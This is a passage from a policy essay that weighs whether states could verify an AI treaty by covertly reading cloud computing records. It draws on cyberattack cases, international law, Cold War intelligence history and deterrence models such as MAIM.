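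The 2017 attack known as NotPetya had a different aim. The attackers hid destructive software in a Ukrainian tax program, and it spread to about 200,000 computers worldwide, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018). It also infected computers in Russia, which Moscow cited when it denied responsibility, Fortune (2018) reported. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. At a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, doctors lost cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week and administrators lost theirs for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*.

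*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces the losses from the companies that were hit to their customers. Eight large listed companies, including Nuance, which ran a cloud-based dictation service for hospitals, reported costs totalling about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, about four times as much, because the companies could not deliver. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most.

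NotPetya is relevant to A's plan even though A wants only to read. Both NotPetya and the SolarWinds campaign began inside software that thousands of organizations trusted, and GAO points out that the SolarWinds intruders could have used their access for far more destructive operations.

The risk to third parties has grown as cloud services connect to each other. In August 2025, intruders stole access tokens from Drift, a customer-chat service, and used them to copy data that hundreds of companies kept with another provider, Salesforce. Google's researchers reported the campaign without attributing it to a government.

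### Which harms come from reading alone

Even if A damages nothing and doesn't intend to misuse anything, it can expose other customers' data. If A searches the cloud company's job records for the laboratory's jobs, it may also see what a drug company or a defense ministry runs, when, and on how many chips. A sudden surge in a drug company's computing can reveal a secret project to anyone watching for it. The exposure is worse if A can also access the data customers store.

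Even an intruder who only reads data causes clean-up costs once the victims find out. A company that discovers an intruder can't assume that nothing was left behind just because it has seen no damage so far, so it has to check everything. If the cloud company in B has 20,000 customers and each spends $5,000 checking its own systems, they would spend $100 million in total because A's officers copied one customer's records. The US government complained of an "undue burden on the mostly private sector victims" in its statement on SolarWinds, as quoted by Bitdefender. SolarWinds itself expected $20 million to $25 million in further expenses, most of them related to the intrusion, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and later agreed to pay its shareholders $26 million, according to SecurityWeek.

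Whether A makes life easier for criminals depends more on how it gets in and what it leaves behind. If A uses an officer's stolen password and then departs, it adds little to the danger. But in the Exchange case, at least ten other hacking groups took part, according to ITPro's *UK blames China for Microsoft Exchange Server attack*. The intruders also left themselves lasting access, which a later software fix did not remove. Microsoft said that 92 percent of customers had installed the fix by the end of March 2021, which would leave 32,000 without it if there were 400,000 customers. The US government conducted its own cyber operations to stop criminals from using the compromised systems for ransomware. In July 2025, Microsoft reported that two Chinese state groups were exploiting new flaws in its SharePoint software, and that a third group was using the same flaws to spread ransomware.

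Providers also lose their customers' trust. SolarWinds expected the share of customers renewing their maintenance contracts to fall from over 90 percent in 2020 to the low or mid-80s in 2021. Crosignani and colleagues found that customers of the companies hit by NotPetya were more likely to switch suppliers, though those companies had stopped delivering. If a treaty openly allowed intrusion, B's cloud companies could lose business before A had entered any of them, because foreign customers could move to a provider in a country outside the treaty.

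Mistrust of updates is more dangerous still. Many companies already delay updates because they fear the updates will interfere with their other software. If they also suspect that updates contain a foreign intelligence service's code, they may wait longer, giving criminals more time to exploit the flaws that the updates fix.

### What state C can demand

Some of the servers are in C, which has not joined the treaty. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent, so B can let A into servers on B's territory but not into those in C, even if the same company owns both. The treaty therefore does not change whether A's intrusion is lawful toward C, which depends on the disputed rule about sovereignty. C may also evict A's officers and publish what it finds, since it never promised not to interfere with verification.

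A could ask C for permission separately. C might agree, perhaps in return for a share of the findings, but other states could still object. Cloud companies store data for people in many countries, and a bank in a fourth state, D, may keep its records on servers in C. D cannot say that A entered its territory, but it has an obvious interest in keeping its bank's records secret.

C may also face demands from A or B. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. This creates a duty to take reasonable preventive steps, which lawyers call due diligence. Suppose A enters B's network through a server in C. If B proves this to C and A's intrusion is unlawful, B could ask C to act against it. C would have to take sides in a dispute over a treaty it declined to sign. Governments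 disagree about whether this duty binds them in cyberspace. A UN expert group listed it among voluntary norms in 2015, and Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet made it a specific rule of customary law. A would have an even weaker case for demanding that C stop the laboratory's forbidden run, because C never accepted the cap.

If A's entry violated C's sovereignty, A would owe C full reparation. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, this can include restoring the earlier situation, paying for financial losses, and giving satisfaction, such as an apology. C might not get much if A had only read data. In *Corfu Channel*, the court awarded Albania no money for the British minesweeping, and treated its declaration that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty as sufficient. C could also claim any clean-up costs it could prove, and bring claims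 on behalf of its own companies. The bank in D would normally need D to bring its claim.

C would also have to prove that A was behind the intrusion, which A's intelligence service would probably deny. If a ransomware gang used an opening that A had left, A would argue that the gang caused the damage. C could answer that this was predictable, especially if A knew that others had found the opening and did nothing. But if the threshold view of sovereignty is right, the entry may not have broken any rule, and C would then have no claim to reparation under these articles, however much its companies had spent.

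### The customers' own right to privacy

Even if B and C both consented, the people whose data A could see would keep their rights under Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. A could argue that checking an arms treaty is a legitimate aim, but opening a hospital's patient files to count a laboratory's chip-hours would be hard to defend as proportionate. Article 17 also binds B. If B lets A into computers on its territory, it must still protect the people who use them, which would presumably require a public law that limits what A may read.

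It is less certain whether A owes anything to people abroad. The United States holds that the covenant does not apply to what it does outside its territory. The European Court of Human Rights read the European convention more broadly in 2023, in a case brought by two men living outside Britain who complained that British intelligence might have intercepted their communications. The court held that any interference with their privacy took place in Britain, where the agencies collected and searched the material. On that reasoning, a European state in A's position would be answerable to the hospital's patients for what its analysts did within its territory with the patients' files.

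### The price of keeping a flaw secret

A may rely on a software flaw that the maker does not know about. If A reports it, the maker can fix it for everybody, but A loses its access. Most intelligence services face this choice from time to time, but verification makes it harder because it requires repeated access. *The End of the Gray Zone* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the 2015 theft of American government personnel files, which has been attributed to China, had to succeed only once. A wants to check the laboratory every year for as long as the treaty lasts, so it has a reason to keep the flaw secret for years.

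NotPetya is the best-known example of a spy agency's hacking tool being reused to harm others. The NSA had developed a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft's software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and by June the Russian military had built it into NotPetya. Microsoft had released a fix before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it, and once NotPetya was inside a network it could also spread to computers that had the fix. The Russian officers who launched the attack bear the main responsibility, but if the NSA had reported the flaw earlier, more computers would have had the fix by June.

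The agency made the opposite choice in 2021. After Microsoft disclosed the first Exchange flaws, the American government found others and had the NSA report them to the company. The White House said the government did so because the flaws could pose a "systemic risk". The same reason would apply to almost any flaw that let A into a large cloud company, and A's own hospitals and banks probably run much the same software.

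A could reply that it did not create the flaw, and that nobody suffers if nobody else finds it. This reply is weaker the more likely someone else is to find the flaw. Suppose the chance is 10 percent a year. Over a five-year treaty, the chance that at least one other party finds it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. If AI tools raised the yearly chance to 40 percent, the five-year chance would be 92 percent. These rates are illustrative, but Bahrami and colleagues argue that AI is removing the human limits on how fast attackers can develop ways into systems. Defenders can search for flaws with the same tools, so A would lose each way in sooner and need a steady supply of new ones. Each new flaw it kept secret would put the same bystanders at risk again.

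A treaty could require A to report a flaw after a fixed time, such as 90 days. This would help bystanders, but A might then have no access if the laboratory began a forbidden run in the fourth month.

### Would limits and compensation be enough?

A and B could write several limits into the treaty to protect bystanders. The table compares three of these limits with a duty to pay compensation.

| Rule | What it would improve | What would remain |
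|---|---|---|
| Targets: A may open only the laboratory's records | Other customers' data stays closed if A obeys | The company and its customers must still check what A did |
| Duration: A must leave after 30 days and report any flaw it used | Criminals have less time to find the same opening | A can copy a great deal in 30 days |
| Method: A may not tamper with software updates or leave access behind | Far fewer organizations are exposed | A's entry into the company's own systems still endangers its customers |
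| Compensation: A pays for clean-up | Bystanders do not bear the cost | Exposed data stays exposed, and A must admit the intrusion |

A state that limits its targets still burdens bystanders and can still be punished. The Russians spied on fewer than 100 of the SolarWinds customers they could have reached, which was fairly precise for an operation of that size, but the others still had to find out whether they were among the victims. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats in response to SolarWinds and other Russian activities. The White House's *Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021) presents the measures as a response to actions against American "sovereignty and interests". The United States spies widely itself, but according to *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack, Seeks to Establish New Norms*,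 a note by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, it wanted to establish that espionage should not affect thousands of private computer systems or cost millions of dollars to repair.

Limiting how long an intrusion lasts would do little to prevent exposure. The group with the Microsoft key took 60,000 State Department emails in about six weeks. At that rate it could have taken over 40,000 in 30 days.

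Limits on intrusion methods seem the most useful, above all a ban on tampering with software updates. Tampering exposes the most organizations and discourages them from installing security fixes. The ban would also hinder A relatively little, because A needs only one company's records.

The best precedent for compensation comes from space law. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space must pay for the damage it does on the ground, even if the launch was lawful and careful. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981. A similar rule in an AI treaty would let the cloud company's customers recover their costs without a ruling on whether A had violated anyone's sovereignty. Although A and B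 cannot impose duties on C, the Vienna Convention allows them to give it rights, so the rule could also cover victims in C.

But the Soviet Union could hardly deny that it had launched the satellite, whereas A would have to admit to an operation it wanted to keep secret. A and B could avoid this by paying into a joint fund that compensated victims of any serious intrusion into a listed cloud company, whoever was responsible. The fund would be expensive because it would also cover intrusions by criminals and other states, and it would give the companies less reason to spend money on security. Even after the fund had paid for the clean-up, patients' exposed records would no longer be private.

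These rules would work much better where there are few bystanders. If the laboratory ran its own data center with no outside customers, A could enter without touching a hospital's files, though keeping a flaw in widely used software secret would still endanger others. A and B could limit intrusion to such sites and forbid it at shared cloud companies. A laboratory that meant to cheat would then rent from a shared cloud company, so the treaty would also need a way to check those companies' records with their cooperation.

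## Did intelligence collection calm or feed the Cold War arms race?

Spying that is lawful and harms no bystanders could still make a rivalry worse. A wants to check B's training runs partly to avoid assuming the worst about them, but B may see the spying as preparation for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other for four decades with aircraft, satellites, cable taps and agents, and historians can now compare what each side believed the other had with much of what it actually had. New intelligence sometimes led a government not to buy weapons, but at other times it caused a crisis or gave someone an argument for buying more.

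### The bomber gap

In the mid-1950s the US Air Force mistakenly believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking it in long-range bombers. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* reports that analysts later blamed the error on a Soviet deception at a 1955 air show. Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, writes that American estimators also erred because they misjudged what Soviet planners thought they needed. Between 1955 and 1957 the estimators projected a Soviet force of 700 to 800 heavy bombers.

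The first good evidence came from the U-2, a CIA spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. In three weeks of June and July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. The Air Force had claimed that Moscow already had almost 100 of its new Bison heavy bombers. The photographs showed no Bisons at any of the nine bomber bases they covered, according to a declassified CIA history (1992). Because of this evidence, the White House refused the Air Force's requests for more B-52s.

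The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* points out that empty bases did not prove that the factories were idle. CIA analysts then studied the aircraft plants and by 1958 had largely ended the bomber scare. According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 used as tankers.

When the CIA lowered its figures in November 1956, the White House could not explain in public how it knew the old ones were too high. Some members of Congress who had never heard of the U-2 suspected that someone had either inflated the old figures to win funding for the Air Force or cut the new ones to save money.

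The U-2 flights also worried President Dwight Eisenhower, who had approved them. He stopped them on 10 July 1956, the same day Moscow handed the US embassy a protest note. He told the CIA's director that if Soviet planes did the same to the United States, "the reaction would be drastic". The State Department printed the Soviet note that month, though writers often say that Moscow kept quiet about the U-2 until 1960.

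### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. By December, American estimators thought the Soviets might have 500 ICBMs by mid-1961. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting of mass production.

The U-2 could not settle the matter. A photograph of a launch site would have shown that the missiles existed, but ruling them out required pictures of every place where they might be. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describe this task as proving a negative. Eisenhower also halted the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests.

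Satellites could cover the whole Soviet Union. The first fully successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. In the spring of 1961 Colonel Oleg Penkovsky, a spy in Moscow, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the American agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, though the Air Force dissented and estimated about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

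The table compares several estimates with the number of launchers the Soviet Union turned out to have. Most of the figures are from Garthoff, but the June 1961 estimate of existing launchers is from a memorandum published by the State Department.

| Date of estimate | Date it was about | Launchers estimated | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | 4 |
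| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1964 | Up to 400 | 209 |
| October 1963 | Mid-1969 | 400 to 700 | 858 |
| October 1964 | Mid-1970 | 400 to 700 | 1,371 |

The last two forecasts were too low. The forecasters assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack. By then satellites were counting existing launchers well, but they could not show how many more Moscow intended to build. A would have a similar problem with the cloud company's job records, which show the runs a laboratory has done but not those it is planning.

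It is harder to name a weapon that Corona kept the United States from buying. Manteuffel, in *An enigma behind the curtain*, writes that Washington "happily reduced missile production" after the missile gap disappeared. But according to the same article, the United States had almost 200 ICBMs in 1961, and in 1966 it had more than 800 land-based Minuteman missiles and 650 Polaris missiles on submarines. According to Weapons and Warfare, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said in 1967 that Washington had built the missiles as insurance because it was unsure of Soviet intentions.

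The discovery did strengthen the American position in the Berlin crisis of 1961, because Khrushchev could no longer bluff. In October a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced American superiority in a speech. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year, and Garthoff traces the Cuban crisis to Soviet strategic weakness. If they are right, the United States alarmed Soviet leaders by revealing the same intelligence that had calmed Washington.

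### Satellite counts and the 1972 agreements

By 1968 American analysts were confident enough to state that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year. They reasoned that Corona satellites would have photographed any that existed. Richard Helms, the director of central intelligence, said in 1972 that confidence in such estimates had allowed Richard Nixon to enter the arms talks and sign an agreement, according to The Space Review. In 1969 Nixon's administration had canceled Corona's planned successor, HEXAGON, to save money, but it reversed the decision after CIA papers showed that the American negotiating proposals depended on the new satellite's photographs.

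The people who ran the satellites were less confident about verification than the diplomats. One officer at the National Reconnaissance Office wrote that the office's main concern was to moderate the "patent optimism" in the government's verification studies. Satellites could show how many launchers a country had, but not easily how many warheads a missile carried or how well a radar worked. The 1972 Interim Agreement therefore limited launchers and postponed the harder question of multiple warheads. Satellites helped to stop the race in launchers, and the number of Soviet ICBM launchers stopped growing at about 1,600, but both countries went on adding warheads.

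### May 1960

On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk. According to Scoville, the plane's main task was to look for ICBM sites, so a flight intended to settle the question of the missile gap caused one of the worst diplomatic failures of the period. Washington first said that a weather plane had gone astray. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody.

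Two weeks later Eisenhower and Khrushchev met the leaders of Britain and France in Paris to discuss Berlin and a ban on nuclear tests. Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but would not apologize, and the summit collapsed before it properly began.

Historians disagree about how much damage the incident did. Some believe it ruined a real chance of a test ban. Others doubt the summit would have achieved much, since the Western leaders had little to offer on Berlin and the two sides still disagreed about inspections. Khrushchev had long known about the flights and had kept dealing with Eisenhower. After the shootdown, he hinted that the president might not have approved the mission. Eisenhower publicly took responsibility, which was honest but made it harder for Khrushchev to keep dealing with him.

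### The sites near Tallinn

In July 1964 a Corona satellite photographed two unfamiliar missile sites, one near Tallinn in Soviet Estonia and the other near Cherepovets, north of Moscow. Neither had any missiles yet. Analysts could see roads, fences and launch positions, but could not tell whether the sites would defend against bombers or ballistic missiles.

If the Tallinn sites were missile defenses, the United States might have to overwhelm them. The reliable way was to send more warheads than the defender had interceptors. If 150 warheads faced 100 interceptors, at least 50 would get through even if every interceptor stopped one. The known missile defense around Moscow eventually had only 64 launchers. But the Soviet Union built the Tallinn system at more than 100 sites with at least 18 launchers each. Those 1,800 or more launchers outnumbered the roughly 1,450 Minuteman and Polaris missiles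 the United States had in 1966. Putting several warheads on each missile would solve this problem.

By 1967 the CIA was sure the system was for shooting down aircraft. An earlier CIA report had described a missile without wings, which suggested a weapon for use above the atmosphere. When analysts looked again, they found that they had misread a shadow and that the missile had wings. They also saw none of the storage buildings that nuclear warheads would need. The head of the Defense Intelligence Agency agreed that a missile defense was unlikely, but considered it dangerous that nobody could rule it out. Air Force intelligence still thought the system could probably stop missiles. The missile, later called the SA-5, was an air-defense weapon, as the CIA had concluded.

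Manteuffel argues that the uncertainty led the United States to build weapons it did not need. The timing partly supports this, since Washington decided to deploy multiple warheads in November 1964, four months after the discovery. But American officials had expected Soviet missile defenses before anyone saw Tallinn. According to a March 1963 estimate, reprinted in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), these defenses might become the largest new Soviet military program. Air Force work on getting past such defenses had sped up in 1961, according to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*. Tallinn was probably one good argument for a program that already had powerful supporters.

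Despite the correction, the United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, three years after the CIA had reached its conclusion. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, and American officials then worried that the new Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in a surprise attack. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how this fear opened the way for a new American build-up, including the MX missile and the Strategic Defense Initiative.

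Photographs alone did not settle whether the Soviet SA-5 antiaircraft missile could easily be converted into a missile defense. During the arms talks in June 1970, a Soviet official confirmed that converting it would mean replacing nearly every component. A CIA officer who was there thought this largely ended the argument. The statement was useful because the CIA had already reached the same conclusion on its own.

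### RYAN and Able Archer

Soviet intelligence had similar difficulty judging American intentions. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the Soviet security service (the KGB), ordered his officers to join military intelligence in watching for preparations for a nuclear attack. The program was called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in Western capitals received lists of warning signs, such as lights on late in defense ministries and unusual activity at blood banks.

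Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, later said that most of his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming. They reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them, and their reports then seemed to confirm Moscow's fears. The signs were also ambiguous, since office lights on late at night could equally be explained by preparations for an attack, a budget deadline or cleaning.

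In November 1983 NATO held a command exercise, Able Archer, that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that they did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. In 1990 a presidential advisory board reviewed the evidence and thought that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, drawing on records from the former Eastern bloc, argued in 2020 that the war scare was a myth. There is good evidence that the alert happened, but much less that the Kremlin panicked. Even on Miles's view, RYAN, the Soviet program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was a poor way of telling an exercise from an attack.

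Gordievsky's own spying may have had the opposite effect. The British learned from him that some Soviet officials took the danger of a Western attack seriously, and they passed this on to Washington. A week after the exercise, Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody intended one. Historians disagree about how much Gordievsky influenced Reagan.

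### Two cable taps

Satellites and aircraft watched from above. The nearest Cold War counterparts to network intrusion were two operations that entered the other side's communications.

In 1954 and 1955 the CIA and British intelligence dug a tunnel about 450 meters long from West Berlin into the Soviet sector and tapped Soviet military telephone cables. They recorded the traffic for eleven months. But George Blake, a British officer who spied for the KGB, had told Moscow about the plan before the digging began. The KGB let the tap run to protect him, and most historians think that it did not warn the Soviet army or plant false messages. The Soviets staged the tunnel's discovery in April 1956 and invited journalists to see it, expecting outrage, but much of the Western press admired the engineering. The Soviet publicity left out the British role while Khrushchev was visiting Britain.

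The Berlin tunnel supplied information about Soviet forces in Germany, which gave no sign of an imminent attack. Garthoff lists taps in Berlin and Vienna among the sources that improved American estimates in the 1950s. There was no arms treaty for them to verify. The CIA also did not know at the time that Moscow could have falsified everything the agency heard. A would run the same risk in the cloud company's network.

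In the early 1970s, in an operation called Ivy Bells, an American submarine attached a recording device to a Soviet navy cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. Submarines returned regularly to collect the tapes. In 1980 Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, sold the secret to the Soviet Union, which removed the device the next year. The Soviet Union did not protest publicly, and there was no crisis comparable to the one over the U-2 in 1960. Most Americans first heard of the tap around the time of Pelton's trial in 1986.

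Much of the record of Ivy Bells is still secret, and no public evidence shows that the tap helped verify an arms agreement. It may still have affected the rivalry. By the early 1980s American intelligence had learned, partly from intercepted communications, historians think, that the Soviet navy planned to keep its missile submarines in protected waters near home. This defensive plan could have reassured the US Navy, but the Navy prepared to attack those submarines early in a conventional war, which threatened the forces Moscow relied on to deter a nuclear strike.

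### Why the results differed

The intrusiveness of a collection method does not by itself explain whether it calmed or fed the arms race. The U-2 violated Soviet airspace on every deep flight, but its photographs helped stop a purchase of bombers. The argument over Tallinn began with photographs from Corona satellites, which entered no one's territory.

The kind of question estimators were trying to answer mattered more. They could count launchers from a good photograph, but a photograph of the same site might not show what its missiles could do. Where the evidence was ambiguous, they leaned toward the worst plausible case. Garthoff explains that they thought an underestimate could bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to more forces than needed. They rarely considered that Soviet forces might partly be a response to American ones, so that the extra forces could themselves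 increase the threat. This suggests that A should prefer evidence it can count, such as chip-hours. If it reads fragments of code to guess how dangerous the resulting model will be, it is more likely to repeat the mistake over Tallinn.

Discovery was not always disastrous. Moscow detected the U-2 in 1956, knew about the Berlin tunnel before the CIA realized it, and removed the Ivy Bells tap. None of these discoveries ended a negotiation. The 1960 U-2 shootdown was different because the Soviets captured the pilot alive, and Washington told a false cover story and then publicly admitted the spying shortly before a summit. A government that discovers spying usually has some choice about how strongly to react, but it has less choice when the discovery is public.

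It also matters whether the target can tell observation from attack. In May 1956, six American reconnaissance planes adapted from bombers crossed the North Pole side by side and entered Soviet airspace in daylight. A radar operator could not have known they carried no bombs. That December, three more converted bombers photographed Vladivostok, and Moscow sent its sharpest protest of the year. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *U-2 Mission*, Eisenhower had insisted on civilian pilots for the U-2 because he thought flights by military pilots would look like an act of war. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Soviet air defenses had mistaken it for an American spy plane, one of which had been in the area earlier that night.

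Satellites caused much less alarm of this sort because, as Scoville notes, they were impractical as platforms for launching weapons. Telephone cable taps could not launch weapons either. A network intrusion collects similar information to a tap, but the target must fear an attack, as with the converted bombers, because the same access could be used for sabotage. The fact that Ivy Bells ended quietly is therefore weak evidence that B would react calmly to an intrusion.

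### Which cases historians know about

Historians learn about spying mostly when it fails publicly or when an agency chooses to declassify a success. The CIA published or commissioned several of the accounts used here, and it has an interest in presenting its work on the bomber gap favorably. Operations that misled or reassured a government without becoming public are probably missing from the record, as are most decisions not to build a weapon, which leave less evidence than weapons do.

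The record is also mainly American. Garthoff complains that historians still lack adequate information on how Soviet intelligence judged the West, though what they have suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western aggressiveness. Nobody can say with much confidence whether Soviet satellites calmed Soviet leaders as Corona calmed American ones. And every case comes from a rivalry that ended without nuclear war. One misread signal could have led to a far worse outcome than any listed here, so the safe endings of these incidents are not strong evidence that such incidents are safe.

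Reassuring estimates could also be wrong. The low forecasts of the 1960s were off by about as many launchers as the high forecasts of the 1950s, according to CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, though the error was a much smaller share of the larger Soviet force. Garthoff thinks the low forecasts worsened the alarm of the 1970s, because officials who had been told to expect a modest force then watched a large one appear. Intelligence that reassures a government for a few years may therefore not make it calmer in the long run.

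### Did budgets matter more?

A skeptic can argue that none of this intelligence affected the race much, because governments bought weapons for domestic reasons and used whatever evidence suited them. The missile gap supports this view. In August 1960 the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, estimated that the Soviet Union would have about 200 ICBMs by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, estimated about 50. British analysts, who had seen much the same raw intelligence but had no stake in the Pentagon's budget, were closer to the truth. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that autumn. An American working group had concluded in April that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the official estimate stayed high for another year.

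The same argument applies to missile defense. Podvig's *Very Modest Expectations* (2012), a note on Soviet estimates of the Moscow system, argues that weapons builders can always say they need more warheads to get through defenses, and defense builders that their system will work. Both claims persuaded governments during the Cold War. By 1969 one American paper, included in *Col. Wood's Papers on the ABM Study*, concluded that there was little need for intelligence on Soviet missile defenses, because the United States had already built or planned enough weapons to overwhelm far more of them than its analysts expected. The paper made an exception for a Tallinn system that could stop missiles.

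But the skeptic would struggle to explain Eisenhower's decision on the B-52s. The Air Force wanted them and many in Congress were alarmed, but he refused because he had the photographs. Nixon, too, could not easily have defended a limit on launchers if the CIA had been unable to count them. Both presidents already wanted restraint, and intelligence made it easier to defend. It did less to hold back leaders who wanted to build, since they could cite whatever uncertainty remained. If A's government signed an AI treaty because it wanted to slow down, good evidence of B's compliance could help it resist demands to speed up. However, Eisenhower could not show Congress his photographs, and A could not show stolen job records to its own skeptics without revealing to B how it got them.

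## Would open toleration of intrusion calm or inflame AI rivalry?

The Cold War powers tolerated much of each other's spying but rarely admitted it. A and B could do the same, or they could declare openly that each expects the other's intelligence service to read its computing records and will not retaliate. Such a declaration could make an AI treaty easier to keep if it reassured both governments, but it would make the treaty less safe if it convinced B that A was preparing to sabotage its laboratories.

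Tolerated intrusion is cyber espionage that the target state knows of or expects and chooses not to punish. State B can tolerate state A's spying and still try to stop it. The targeted cloud company would continue to evict every intruder it found, but B would not respond with sanctions, expulsions or an attack of its own. B would be conceding much more if it promised to leave A's access in place.

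### Tacit, public and by treaty

Under tacit toleration, B does not react. Both governments can deny everything, so B's ministers never have to explain why foreign spies go unpunished. American and Soviet arms inspectors worked under a similar understanding. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) reports that their teams routinely had an intelligence component, which neither side advertised but both accepted. The weakness of this approach is that A has to guess the limits from B's reactions, because nobody has stated whether it may read job records, training code or both. A new government in B may also react differently. A 2026 book by Vaynman argues that this kind of domestic uncertainty can lead rivals to hedge by replacing an informal understanding with a lightly monitored agreement.

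B could instead announce that it will not retaliate when A reads job records, but will treat copying weights or entering military networks as a hostile act. No government appears to have made such an offer to a rival's hackers. The announcement would give A clear limits, which should encourage restraint, and A could still refuse to confirm any particular operation. But B's government would lose its own deniability. The opposition could ask why it was letting a rival into private companies, and if an intrusion went wrong, the ministers behind the policy would face pressure to respond harshly, as Khrushchev did once the U-2 flights became public.

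A treaty right to intrude turns B's policy of tolerating intrusion into an obligation. A no longer has to deny its intrusions and can use what it finds in a formal complaint. B's government has to win domestic support in advance, which is hard, but its successor cannot drop the arrangement immediately. The limits on A also become binding, though B can enforce them only if it can see what A does in the network, which makes A's method less secret.

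### The case for letting rivals look

B's statement that the laboratory obeys the cap is not enough to stop A from planning for the worst. A may find records it took itself more convincing than records B selected. B also has less reason to cheat if it expects A to look.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, build a theory of deterrence that depends on such knowledge. They predict that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the winner could dominate everyone else. The possible steps escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally physical strikes on data centers. If both sides expect this, neither gains by racing ahead. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction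 in nuclear strategy.

A state cannot deter a project it does not know about, and it may attack without cause if it mistakes ordinary computing for a bid for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) therefore treats "sufficient visibility and sabotage capability" on each side as a condition of stability. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spying, combined with some agreed verification, to make deterrence more stable. On this view, a government that keeps out every spy makes its rival more likely to attack.

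How much A must see depends on what B could gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, work this out in a model where A monitors and B may secretly arm. In each period, B's attempt succeeds with probability λ, and A detects an unfinished attempt with probability τ. B pays k to try and gains G if it succeeds. If A finds out, B loses up to S, the surplus that the agreement creates and that A can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving aside the lower value of future benefits, B complies if:

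(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is B's expected loss, which includes λ because success also reveals the cheating. If λ is 0.2, k is 1, S is 15 and G is 50, the right side is 9 and A needs a 50 percent chance of detection. If G, the value to B of a successful secret run, were 70, A would need an 83 percent chance.

When A's own intelligence reaches the required level, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which needs no inspections. Their examples include the limits on large warships between the world wars, which governments could reliably check by espionage. Better spying can therefore make possible a treaty that the parties would otherwise refuse. However, the same model implies that warships are easier to limit this way than cyber weapons, because battleships are easy to distinguish from civilian products. Forbidden AI training runs are also hard to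 identify because they look much like permitted ones.

There is also a historical argument for tolerance. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a scholarly exchange on cyber conflict, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argues that the contest between American and Soviet intelligence was costly but informative, because each side learned what the other cared about and where it would resist. The two sides may have had to accept this low-level competition to avoid something worse.

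### Whether rivals could see enough

Critics of MAIM doubt that spies could supply the knowledge it needs. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress, since better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that had needed far less computing power than its American rivals. A breakthrough could also come faster than an intelligence service can report it, and the work may be spread across a dozen laboratories with several sites each. An observer may therefore miss an advance or see one that isn't there. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, for instance, Washington might mistake this for a push toward superintelligence.

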